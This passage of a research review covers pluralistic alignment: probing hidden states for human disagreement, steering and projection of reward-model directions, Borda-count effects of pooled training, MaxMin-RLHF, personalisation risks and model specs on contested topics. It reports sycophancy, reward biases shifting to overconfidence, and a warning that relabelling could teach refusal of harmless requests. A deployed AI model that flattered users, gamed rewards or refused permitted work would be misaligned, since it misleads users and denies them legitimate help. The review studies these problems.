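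The closest work is on ambiguity. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, compared hidden states for pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which was ambiguous. Adding the average difference to a model's hidden states changed its judgments of ambiguity, but only weakly. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) reports that clear and ambiguous medical questions are linearly separable in hidden states. Neither result is about human disagreement, which differs from ambiguity because people can disagree about a clear question, such as "Should abortion be legal?", and may all read an ambiguous sentence the same way.

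A direct test would train a probe to predict the variance or entropy of human labels from the hidden states of prompts. Entropy is −Σ p log p over the possible labels, and is highest when they are equally common. For preference pairs, the probe's input must stay the same when the responses swap places. If h_A and h_B are the hidden states for the two responses, both h_A + h_B and the squared entries of h_A − h_B meet this requirement.

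Each test item needs many labels, because entropy estimates from few annotators are biased (*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, 2026). For an evenly split yes-or-no question, the true entropy is 1 bit, but the estimate averages 0.83 bits with five annotators and about 0.97 with 25. *Artificial Hivemind* has enough labels per item but only 50 prompts, too few to train a probe with thousands of weights. Researchers could train the probe on a larger set with fewer labels per item, where the noise partly averages out, and keep the items with many labels for the test.

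Topic is the most obvious confounder. If political prompts are usually divisive and cooking prompts are not, a probe that only detects political content will look successful. The researchers should hold out whole topics and check whether the probe can also rank prompts by disagreement within a topic. They should match items on length, and match pairs on the difference in length as well. Difficulty needs a separate control, because people also give different answers to hard arithmetic problems. Including questions with known answers would show whether the probe responds to errors, and adjusting for the model's uncertainty would show whether the probe detects anything beyond that uncertainty.

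Researchers should run the same test on a simple model that uses only the words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes for other properties with text-only baselines on identical data splits. Some baselines will be easy to beat. In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), 20 formal features of sentences predicted which items had above-median entropy with an AUC of only 0.606. Word counts may do much better on prompts about politics or religion.

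Finally, some annotators should judge the same items again after a delay. Their repeat answers show how much more often two people disagree about an item than one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. If the probe's score predicts this difference, it measures division between people. If it predicts both kinds of disagreement equally well, it may only be detecting items that people are unsure about. As another check, the probe should give similar scores to essays for and against abortion rights.

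## Changing behaviour along a direction

A direction that predicts how texts or people differ may still be useless for changing a model's behaviour. Developers can try to change behaviour by adding the direction to hidden states, removing it from them, or changing how much a reward depends on it.

### Three operations and a problem of overlap

Let v be a direction of length 1. Steering adds a multiple of it to the hidden state while the model runs:

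h ← h + αv

The sign of α sets which way the text moves along the axis. Projection instead removes everything the hidden state has along the direction:

h ← h − (h·v)v

Reweighting leaves the hidden states alone and changes the reward that training uses:

r ← r + c(h·v)

In a reward model with a linear final step, r = w·h + b, projecting v out of the last hidden state is the same as replacing w with w − (w·v)v. Removal is therefore a reweighting, w + cv, with c = −(w·v). Steering the last hidden state would not change the predicted preferences, because it adds the same amount to every reward and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards. Steering is useful in an assistant, where later layers turn the changed hidden state into different text.

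All three operations are harder when axes overlap. Suppose bluntness is the direction (1, 0) and brevity is (0.6, 0.8), which gives them a cosine of 0.6. Steering one unit towards bluntness also raises the projection on brevity by 0.6. Now suppose a reward is the sum of the two projections, and the developer wants to stop rewarding bluntness.

| Reward | Direction w | Gain from one unit along bluntness | Gain from one unit along brevity |
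|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Bluntness projected out | (0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.64 |
| Bluntness term dropped | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |

Projection stops the reward from changing with bluntness, but it also makes the reward increase less with brevity. Dropping the bluntness term leaves the brevity term intact, but that term still rewards bluntness. A developer who knows both directions can use the vector (0, 1.25), which gives a gain of 0 for bluntness and 1 for brevity. This correction requires knowing every direction that overlaps, and it magnifies errors when the overlap is large. If the cosine between the two directions were 0.95, the second entry would have to be 3.2.

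### Removing biases from reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used projection to remove unwanted preferences from five reward models. To find a direction for hedging, they wrote each answer in two versions, one beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They subtracted the average final hidden state of the plain versions from that of the hedged versions. They found a direction for length in the same way, using long and short correct solutions to school mathematics problems.

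The table shows results before and after projection. Accuracy is the percentage of cases in which the model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. The last column shows how many points of accuracy the model lost when the correct answer was hedged.

| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct answers | Accuracy, long correct answers | Points lost to hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | 9.4 → −3.6 |
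| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | 27.1 → 0.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, favoured long answers whether or not they were correct, so removing the length direction left its accuracy near chance. The four newer models penalised long answers, probably because their developers had tried to train out a preference for length. Removing the direction reduced this penalty, although the change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not significant.

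The average penalty for hedging fell from 22.6 points to about zero. On the examples that define the direction, a linear reward must give hedged and plain answers the same average score after projection, because the average difference between their hidden states is a multiple of v. The penalty also disappeared on new questions, where projection doesn't guarantee this result. Removing several directions together lowered general accuracy on the RewardBench2 benchmark only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3% on average.

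Projection can also remove useful information. In Skywork-Llama-8B, removing the confidence directions lowered the correlation between the model's preferred confidence label (low, medium or high) and the correctness of the answer from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing only half of the projection left the correlation unchanged. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39.

One direction was not enough to correct sycophancy, which the researchers measured as agreement with an answer the user suggests. On questions from the BigBench benchmark, projection cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model would otherwise get wrong, it also cut agreement with correct suggestions from 57.0% to 16.8%. A direction for agreement does not distinguish these cases, because agreement is desirable only when the user is right.

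Fein and colleagues also consider sensitivity to particular language models' writing styles too complex for a linear correction, but their evidence for this is less clear. A linear classifier detected style with an AUC of 0.66–0.85, which fell to 0.53–0.62 after they removed one direction. Little linear information remained, so the difficulty may be that linear directions capture style poorly to begin with. Yet they classify position bias, a preference for answers at certain places in a list, as simple, even though its AUC started at about 0.65 in two of the five models.

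### Reward heads that rise together

ArmoRM, an open reward model built on Llama 3 8B, seems well suited to adjusting one value at a time. It has 19 linear heads with labels such as helpfulness, safety, honesty and verbosity, and a small network weights their scores according to the prompt. For every head, a linear probe on the hidden states predicts whether a response scores above the median with 74–92% accuracy, as expected, because each head is itself a linear function of those states.

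The scores are strongly correlated across 1,600 responses from HH-RLHF. The rank correlation is 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness, 0.86 between safety and honesty, and 0.71 between safety and helpfulness. Responses that score one standard deviation higher on helpfulness therefore typically score about 0.7 standard deviations higher on safety.

The heads' weight vectors are nearly at right angles, so the overlap in the two-dimensional example is not the main reason their scores are alike. Scores can be much more alike than the directions used to compute them, as with the population directions that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to two halves of their annotators. Making the weight vectors exactly perpendicular would therefore not separate the scores.

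Some of the correlation may come from the prompts, because a harmful request could produce low scores on many heads whatever the response. A developer choosing between responses to the same prompt needs the correlation within prompts, which can differ from the overall one. Fein and colleagues tested an earlier correction for length. It cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts, but the average size of the correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116.

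ArmoRM's heads can track the attributes they are named for when two responses differ mainly in that attribute. On HelpSteer2 pairs chosen to differ mainly in verbosity, the verbosity head identifies the wordier response 95% of the time. On pairs chosen to differ mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness head picks the more helpful response 67% of the time, and the safety head does so 71% of the time. With only 200 pairs, that gap could be due to chance.

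### Training can shift a bias to another axis

When a reward stops favouring one property, training may push harder on another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this with a penalty on length:

r_new = r − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

They trained a small Llama model four times at each of three penalty strengths, λ = 0, 4 and 8. At λ = 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on factual questions from TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

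Dropping hedges shortens a response and tends to raise its score from a reward model, which explains the rise in confidence. The fall in accuracy may have another cause, such as less room to work out an answer. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish removing a bias from shifting it to another property, even if the score has access to the true reward. The result of training also depends on the original model. In the usual setup, the best policy is

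π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the original model and β controls how far training may move from it. The proof constructs four original models that share the same edited reward and the same test results, but whose training ends in four different outcomes. One loses the bias cleanly and improves, one improves but acquires another bias, one acquires another bias and gets worse, and one gets worse without acquiring another.

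A developer therefore has to examine the responses that the edited reward produces or selects, and measure other properties besides the targeted one. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to establish a clean removal. Projection did fairly well in a partial test of this kind, in which reward models chose the best of 64 responses. Removing the length direction improved the length-adjusted quality of the choices for four of the five models and worsened it for the fifth.

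### Steering political viewpoints

Kim and colleagues showed that adding a liberal–conservative direction changes the slant of a model's essays. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) tests whether the same kind of direction affects other tasks. The method adds αση to the output of selected attention heads, where α is a scaling factor, η is the head's direction and σ is the standard deviation of its activations.

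In the first task, models judged whether 240 policy statements were liberal or conservative. Steering Llama-2 to the left made it label more statements conservative, as if it were judging them from a more liberal position. The correlation between steering strength and the average label was between −0.72 and −0.99, depending on the number of heads. Llama-3.1 mostly showed the opposite effect, with correlations from 0.43 to 0.94 at four of five settings and −0.55 at the fifth. The paper's stated scale for the labels would reverse these signs, but its description of Llama-2's answers supports this reading. Each correlation comes from averages at seven strengths, so it measures the trend's consistency but not its size.

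In the second task, models predicted whether a liberal or conservative voter would choose Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Steering hardly affected the answers for liberals, which is reasonable because the prompt had already stated their politics. For conservatives, steering Llama-2 to the right made it predict Biden more often, while Llama-3.1's answers shifted as intended and Qwen-2.5's barely changed.

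In the third task, Llama-2 had to rewrite the statements neutrally. Steering shifted the rewrites in the intended direction, but steering to the right sometimes made them incoherent.

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B with directions they derived from English texts. They measured the effect with the Political Compass Test, in which respondents agree or disagree with 62 statements. Steering shifted the model's answers in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

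The side effects varied greatly by language. At the researchers' main setting, steering towards the liberal end raised the average number of unusable Turkish answers from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62. Steering towards the conservative end raised the Romanian figure from 2.9 to 25.6. In English and Slovenian, the average never exceeded 1.4. The apparent shift in Turkish is therefore based on fewer than half of the statements, and a developer who checked only English would have missed the rise in unusable answers.

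### What predicts reliable steering

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat to find out why some are easier to steer than others. For each behaviour, Braun took questions with two possible answers, only one of which showed the behaviour. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states for the two answers, the steering vector is

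s = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

Two measurements predicted how well s would work. One is the average cosine between s and the individual differences, which is high when the differences all point in roughly the same direction. The other is how well s separates the two sets of answers:

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

where m and var are the mean and variance of each set's projections on s. Higher values of either measure went with larger steering effects and with fewer questions on which the model moved the wrong way.

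Collecting more data or changing the prompts seems unlikely to make steering more reliable. For most behaviours, 150 examples gave almost the same vector as 500. Braun also tried seven kinds of training prompt, including some with instructions and worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, but none clearly worked better than the others, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

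Braun found another direction that completely separated the two sets of answers, even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. This is weak evidence that the behaviour could be read from the model's representations, because with 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 examples, some direction will separate almost any two sets.

### Directions that work in reverse

A direction that separates examples well may not steer the model as intended. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports directions that detect a property well but suppress it when added. In one attention head of Qwen 2.5 14B, a direction distinguished wealth-seeking answers from others with an AUC of 0.97, but the more of it the researchers added, the less the model favoured those answers.

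A thermostat shows how this can happen. Its sensor reading rises with room temperature, but warming the sensor directly makes the thermostat turn the heating off. Later parts of a language model may likewise counteract a signal, although the study does not establish this.

In each of three models, the researchers found three such vectors for each of five properties, including truthfulness and refusal. They searched for the strongest cases and confirmed the effect on separate questions, so the results show that inverted vectors occur widely but don't measure what share of directions are inverted.

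They also developed a test for inverted vectors that does not require generating text. They add a vector at one head and measure whether projections on the property's directions in later heads rise or fall. A fall suggests that the vector is inverted. The sign of the average change correctly classified 81% of 90 selected vectors. Reversing the flagged vectors improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%.

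### Using a contested axis

If a developer constructs a direction for a contested axis by subtracting rejected from chosen responses in the original bakery split, the opposing choices largely cancel, leaving an average difference of 0.15, as in the principal component example. The average cosine between the individual differences and the resulting vector is also 0.15, so Braun's results suggest that the vector would steer poorly. Subtracting hedged from blunt versions of the same answers avoids this cancellation, because the calculation doesn't depend on which version anyone preferred.

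A direction that predicts annotators' choices needs a separate test before a developer uses it to control a model's behaviour. Robbani's patching experiments illustrate the risk of skipping that test. To test a bluntness direction, the developer could steer the model along it at several strengths and have people rate the answers for bluntness, length and accuracy. The test should include the languages and kinds of request that the assistant will handle.

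Values that are correlated in a population are harder to separate. Suppose everyone in the data who wants blunt answers also wants short ones, and everyone who wants hedged answers wants long ones, always in the same proportion. A reward model can then predict all their choices with a single direction that combines bluntness and brevity. If a new user wants blunt but detailed advice, steering along that direction will make the advice blunter but also shorter.

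More choices from the same annotators would not separate the two preferences, because none of them wants one without the other. The developer would need annotators with less common combinations of preferences, or matched examples that vary bluntness while keeping length fixed. Matched examples can provide a direction for bluntness, but the developer needs the new user's own choices to determine how much weight to give it.

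## What training should do with a contested axis

A developer who can move a model along a contested axis still has to decide where to place it and whether to use the same position for every user. Leaving the axis alone doesn't avoid the decision, because pooled training already combines people's preferences in a particular way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues more generally that every objective for learning from preferences amounts to a rule for collective decisions.

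### The voting rule inside pooled training

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. The Borda count of a response is its average share of wins:

BC(a) = (1/N) Σₖ p(a, k)

Here N is the number of responses and p(a, k) is the share of pooled choices between a and k that favor a, with p(a, a) set to ½. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a reward model that can give any response any reward, and a penalty on large rewards.

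The reason is short. Where the loss is lowest its gradient is zero, which for every response a gives

Σₖ p(a, k) = Σₖ σ(r(a) − r(k)) + c·r(a)

with a positive constant c that comes from the penalty. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a higher reward always goes with a higher Borda count.

The bakery question could have three answers: a blunt A, a hedged B and an even more hedged C. Suppose 51% of people want the bluntest advice and rank them A, B, C. The other 49% like B best, find C too vague and dislike A most.

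| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but the Borda count puts B first. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices without the penalty gives B a reward 0.71 higher than A's, so it predicts that B beats A 67% of the time, when the true figure is 49%. With these two rankings, A comes first only if more than two-thirds of the population supports it.

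Choosing B is easy to defend if people's strength of feeling roughly follows their rankings. Nobody puts B last, whereas 49% put A last. If first, second and third choices are worth 2, 1 and 0 to each person, B averages 1.49 and A averages 1.02. The defence fails if the 51% care strongly about getting A and hardly distinguish B from C. It is also weak if C is in the data only because a language model happened to write it. Without C, A wins by 51 to 49, so whoever generates the candidates can change the winner.

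Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count is the average of its percentile in each person's ranking. This puts everyone's preferences on the same scale, so intense feelings count for little. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Pooled training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly and harms a minority badly. But they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

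The Borda count ranks responses by their average reward when people's departures from that average follow the same distribution for every response and are independent across responses. A contested axis violates this condition, because someone who likes bluntness more than average will rate all blunt responses higher.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 51% all pretended to prefer C to B, the averages would be 51% for A, 49% for B and 50% for C, so A would win. More than 92% of them would have to misreport for A to win, so this is mainly a danger when annotators can coordinate.

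Real training meets the theorem's conditions only approximately. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can produce a vast range of outputs, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that the model changes as developers collect more data. The theorem is therefore a good guide to what pooled training tends to favour, but it does not reliably predict which output will win when the alternatives are closely matched.

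### Matching the population

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three alternatives to training for an average preference. A model can reproduce a population's mix of answers, present every reasonable answer at once, or answer from whichever perspective it is asked to take.

The first, distributional pluralism, requires that for every prompt x and answer y

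P(the model answers y to x) = P(a member of population G answers y to x)

Distributional pluralism is the natural goal when a model stands in for a population, for example to try out a survey before sending it to people. Standard training works against it. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give A or B. In the original bakery split, the pooled reward difference is 0.31, so by the formula for the best policy in the usual setup, the trained model gives answer A 57.6% of the time if β is 1, but 95.5% of the time if β is 0.1. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that standard alignment does reduce distributional pluralism.

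When an assistant answers one person at a time, matching the population leaves it to chance whether each user gets the answer they prefer. If 60% of users prefer A and the model gives A 60% of the time, only 52% of users get the answer they prefer (0.6² + 0.4²). Always giving A would satisfy 60%. Sorensen and colleagues add that the model would voice harmful opinions as often as the population does, unless the developer first ruled some answers out. It is also not obvious whether a general-purpose assistant should match its users, the citizens of one country or everyone.

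### Covering every reasonable answer

The Overton window is the range of opinions a society finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues adapt the term and call a model Overton-pluralistic if its response includes all the reasonable answers to a question. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A developer could survey people, group their answers by meaning, keep the groups with enough support, and check how many a response includes.

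They recommend this for advice, because one-sided advice from a model can sway people's judgment, while a range of views encourages them to deliberate. PRISM provides some support for this. Movva and colleagues found that a neutral discussion of religion raised a response's win rate by 9 percentage points, whereas refusing to express an opinion on a controversial topic lowered it by 14. At least on average, these annotators apparently wanted the model to discuss the subject in a balanced way.

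The main danger is false balance. If the threshold for "reasonable" is too low, the response will present a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that 2024 models had difficulty doing this.

The method also works better for some axes than for others. A single response can describe both sides of the abortion debate, but it can't be both blunt and hedged, or both short and long. An answer that covers every view of the bakery plan will be long and full of conditions, which suits people who like hedging. This is a serious limitation because verbosity is the most common source of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

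Researchers have begun to train models directly to give pluralistic answers. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a base model with models of particular communities and used another model to merge their outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to produce such answers by itself.

### Adapting to each user

A steerably pluralistic model takes a prompt x and an attribute a, such as a value, a culture or a school of thought, and gives an answer that faithfully reflects that attribute. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a case of this, where the attribute is one user's values. In the bakery example, the people who want blunt advice get A and the rest get B, so in principle everyone gets the answer they prefer. Sorensen and colleagues argue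 that a model fixed to one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it.

Steering by group also risks stereotyping, because people who share a broad attribute still differ from one another. Personal weights would avoid this if developers could learn them, but Eldagla and colleagues found no measurable gain from personal directions in Community Alignment or PRISM. Until such directions predict choices better, a setting that lets users choose whether they want blunt answers is likely to be more reliable than inferring this preference from a few choices.

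Even accurate personalisation needs limits. Sorensen and colleagues want models that people can steer to many attributes within an acceptable range, but they concede that setting that range requires the same arbitrary judgments as deciding which answers are reasonable. In 2023, Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the work on PRISM, and three co-authors proposed a policy framework for personalisation "within bounds". Movva and colleagues cite this framework on the risk of echo chambers and recommend that developers personalise low-risk features such as format, but not politics.

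### Why politics differs from format

If an assistant wrongly infers that a user likes lists, the user sees the lists and can ask for paragraphs. But if it wrongly infers that a user is conservative and leaves out the best liberal arguments, the user may never notice.

Political personalisation can also remove the evidence needed to correct it. Once an assistant shows a user only conservative answers, the user's choices provide no information about the liberal–conservative axis, so the fitted weight stays the same even if the user's views change. An echo chamber could plausibly form this way, but Movva and colleagues did not measure whether this happens. Testing it would require following users for months, with some randomly assigned to an assistant that does not adapt its politics.

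A personal weight also indicates which framing a particular person is likely to approve of, so an operator could use it to persuade different people to favour the same product or candidate for different reasons. A model that learns only from a user's approval may drift towards such framing without anyone intending it. Format is less useful for persuasion, although a clear layout can make a weak argument look stronger.

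The weights may also reveal who the user is. Suppose half of users are on each side of politics, and a political weight is positive for 80% of one side and 20% of the other. A positive weight then raises the probability that a user belongs to the first side from 50% to 80%. If a format weight is positive for 55% of the first side and 45% of the other, a positive value raises the probability only to 55%. But five independent format weights like this, all indicating the first side, would raise it to 73%. A developer who stores only harmless-looking preferences may therefore still have enough information to guess users' politics fairly well.

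Restricting personalisation to format works only if steering along the format direction changes nothing else. Steering along one axis often moves a model along others, so the developer should check that users who get paragraphs don't also get a different political slant from users who get lists.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose that training should maximise the reward of whichever group does worst:

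max over π of [ min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

The second term, as in ordinary training, keeps the model π close to the original model π_ref. The method first sorts the annotators into groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best explains their choices, refits each reward model to its assigned annotators, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Then, in every round of training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates π in that group's favour.

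The argument for this comes from egalitarian theories of social choice, which hold that a society should raise the welfare of its worst-off members first. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a model trained on one pooled reward serves each distinctive group worse than a model made for that group would. The minimum shortfall grows with the group's distinctiveness and shrinks with its share of the population. But the theorem isn't an argument for MaxMin in particular, because no single model can be best for two groups that want opposite things.

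In the first MaxMin experiment, 80% of the preferences were for positive film reviews and 20% were for short ones. GPT-2, a small model, wrote positive but long reviews when trained on the pooled reward, and positive, short reviews when trained with MaxMin. This was an easy case because each group was indifferent to what the other wanted, so one review could please both.

The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups that GPT-4 simulated. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a pooled reward model predicted only 42% of the smaller group's choices correctly, worse than guessing. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, judging by each group's tastes in turn.

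| Groups | Pooled reward, groups equal in size | Pooled reward, first group ten times larger | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% | 57.5% / 60.0% |
| Pair 2 | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% |
| Pair 3 | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

MaxMin did best for the worse-off group in every pair. The column for equal groups is the fairest comparison because MaxMin's simulated users were evenly divided. In that column, the worse-off group gained between 0.8 and 5.5 points. The test used only 50 prompts, which gives each percentage a standard error of about 7 points, so the evidence for a benefit comes from the consistent pattern rather than any single difference.

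*MPO* (2025) objects on practical grounds that balancing competing rewards makes training unstable and that training several reward models is expensive. A deeper problem is that "worst-off" has no fixed meaning here. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards doesn't change that group's predicted choices, but it can change which group is worst off. Take the bakery groups with reward differences of +2 and −2, let q be the probability that the assistant gives answer A, and ignore the KL term.

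| Where both groups' rewards are set to zero | Group that prefers A | Group that prefers B | Result of MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| At answer B | 2q | −2q | Always B |
| At answer A | −2(1 − q) | 2(1 − q) | Always A |
| Halfway between | 2q − 1 | 1 − 2q | Each answer half the time |

The same preferences can thus justify any of the three policies, depending on where the developer sets the zero point. The developer could use the average reward of the original model's answers, for instance, but would have to justify that choice separately.

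MaxMin also ignores group size. This protects minorities such as the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but it equally protects a small group that wants instructions for hurting people. The rule is therefore acceptable only after somebody has decided which preferences may count.

### Axes that training should not accommodate

Training need not accommodate some disagreements, such as those that come from errors or unclear instructions. Requests that endanger other people are a separate case, because the annotators who approve an answer are not the people it would hurt.

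In the LMArena data, three of the five features with the largest effects on users' choices are potentially unsafe, and the largest is a dislike of refusals. Movva and colleagues found that in pairs with high values of that feature, one response had usually been right to refuse a toxic request, while the other often gave unsafe content. Users overwhelmingly chose the one that didn't refuse. By contrast, HH-RLHF annotators marked down responses that engaged with violent or illegal requests by 14 points. A developer who merges the two datasets therefore trains the model on contradictory preferences.

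The researchers ranked the LMArena pairs by the strength of the feature and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of them. They then trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B on the edited data and tested it on RewardBench 2. Its accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9% with the original labels, below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2% after 1,000 swaps. Accuracy on the other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

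The result is good evidence that a small number of labels can cause much of the damage, and that a named feature helps to find them. The researchers overruled the users because they thought a model should not satisfy those preferences, and the benchmark reflects the same view of what counts as safe. The result is therefore not evidence that the users were mistaken about their own preferences. Overruling annotators also has effects beyond training. When Movva and colleagues applied the same correction to LMArena's public ranking of chatbots, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

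A developer who uses this method should publish which feature triggered the swaps and examine a sample of the swapped labels by hand. Since the feature marks all refusals, swapping too many labels could teach a model to refuse harmless requests.

### Helping people reflect first

All these procedures take people's recorded choices as given. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) address the problem of constructed preferences by helping people reflect before a model learns from their answers.

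In their system, a person first comments on a varied set of examples of an AI agent's behaviour. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others to consider, and the person explains why each does or doesn't matter. The system then asks about the example it is least sure of, measuring uncertainty as

U = 1 − |P(acceptable) − P(unacceptable)|

Finally, a language model reads the whole conversation and judges new examples on the person's behalf.

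Twenty-one participants used the system to define "respectful" behaviour for an agent picking apples in a small grid world, and nine used it for dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another. Each then labelled 50 new cases. The system predicted these labels 9–12% more accurately than a version without the reflective conversation.

The participants were few, all came from one university, and none judged an assistant's answers. They also labelled the test cases after the conversation, so if the language model's suggestions changed how they saw the task, the system would predict their labels better partly because it had influenced them. Having people label cases before the conversation and again some weeks after it would show whether reflection produces lasting views or only temporary agreement with the model's suggestions.

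Reflection could also change how divided people are. Some of the 60% who like the blunt bakery advice might decide, once asked, that they had only wanted a short answer. Others might become firmer in their preference, which would make the disagreement clearer but not smaller.

### Developers' rules on contested topics

A developer can also decline to take a side and have the model describe the disagreement. OpenAI has put such rules in its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that an earlier version asked models to take an objective point of view by default, while letting users request any point on the spectrum of opinion. McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* describes a rule against steering users through selective emphasis. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* justifies the approach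 on the grounds of intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should help people explore and debate even difficult subjects.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, and organises the rules around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how a model should use past conversations and stored memories to judge what a user wants. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should adapt to this context without overgeneralising from it, overriding the details of a request or exposing private information.

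Under the revised Spec, a model may also point out that a user could regret an angry email, but it may not act on its own prediction of what the user would decide on reflection. For a contested axis, this would allow an assistant to mention the reasons for the hedged bakery advice to someone who wants a blunt answer, but not to withhold the blunt answer because it predicts they would come to prefer hedging.

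Mowshowitz reports that models should, where possible, use what they know about a user silently or naturally. This rule is in tension with the others. It is harmless when a model is choosing between paragraphs and lists, but if an answer about taxes silently adapts to a user's history, the user cannot tell that somebody else would have read a different answer.

Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with the Spec's reliance on rules and principles. Rules are easier for outsiders to check, but a model with good judgment may better handle a dispute that no rule anticipated. Neither kind of document guarantees the behaviour it describes. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models, most now superseded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Claude's constitution 84% of the time on average. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation.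 OpenAI's models tended to do better at presenting varied political opinions.

Critics object that neutrality can be shallow. A comment in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* says institutions often resort to vague both-sidesism to avoid looking biased, and proposes that models separate facts from values instead. In the bakery example, the model would give the failure rate of new bakeries as a fact and leave the user to weigh security against independence. This is a better rule than giving every opinion equal space, though people also disagree about which claims are facts.

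Neutrality also depends on a reference point. The zero point of the liberal–conservative direction that Kim and colleagues found is based on votes in the US Congress, so a model held there would be neutral between American legislators but might look slanted in France or India. Companies also have their own reasons to avoid taking sides. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals.

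### What measurement can settle

Advocates of these procedures disagree partly about facts that experiments could establish and partly about who may decide for others.

| Issue | What a study can measure | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable answers | How often annotators contradict themselves | Whether inconsistent annotators lose their say |
| Population | How the answers of different populations divide | Which population the assistant should represent |
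| Strength of feeling | What people would give up to get their preferred answer | Whether a few strong preferences outweigh many weak ones |
| Personalisation | Whether it narrows users' views or reveals their identity | How much of either is acceptable if users consent |
| Unsafe requests | How often an answer leads to harm | Who may overrule users, and at what level of risk |

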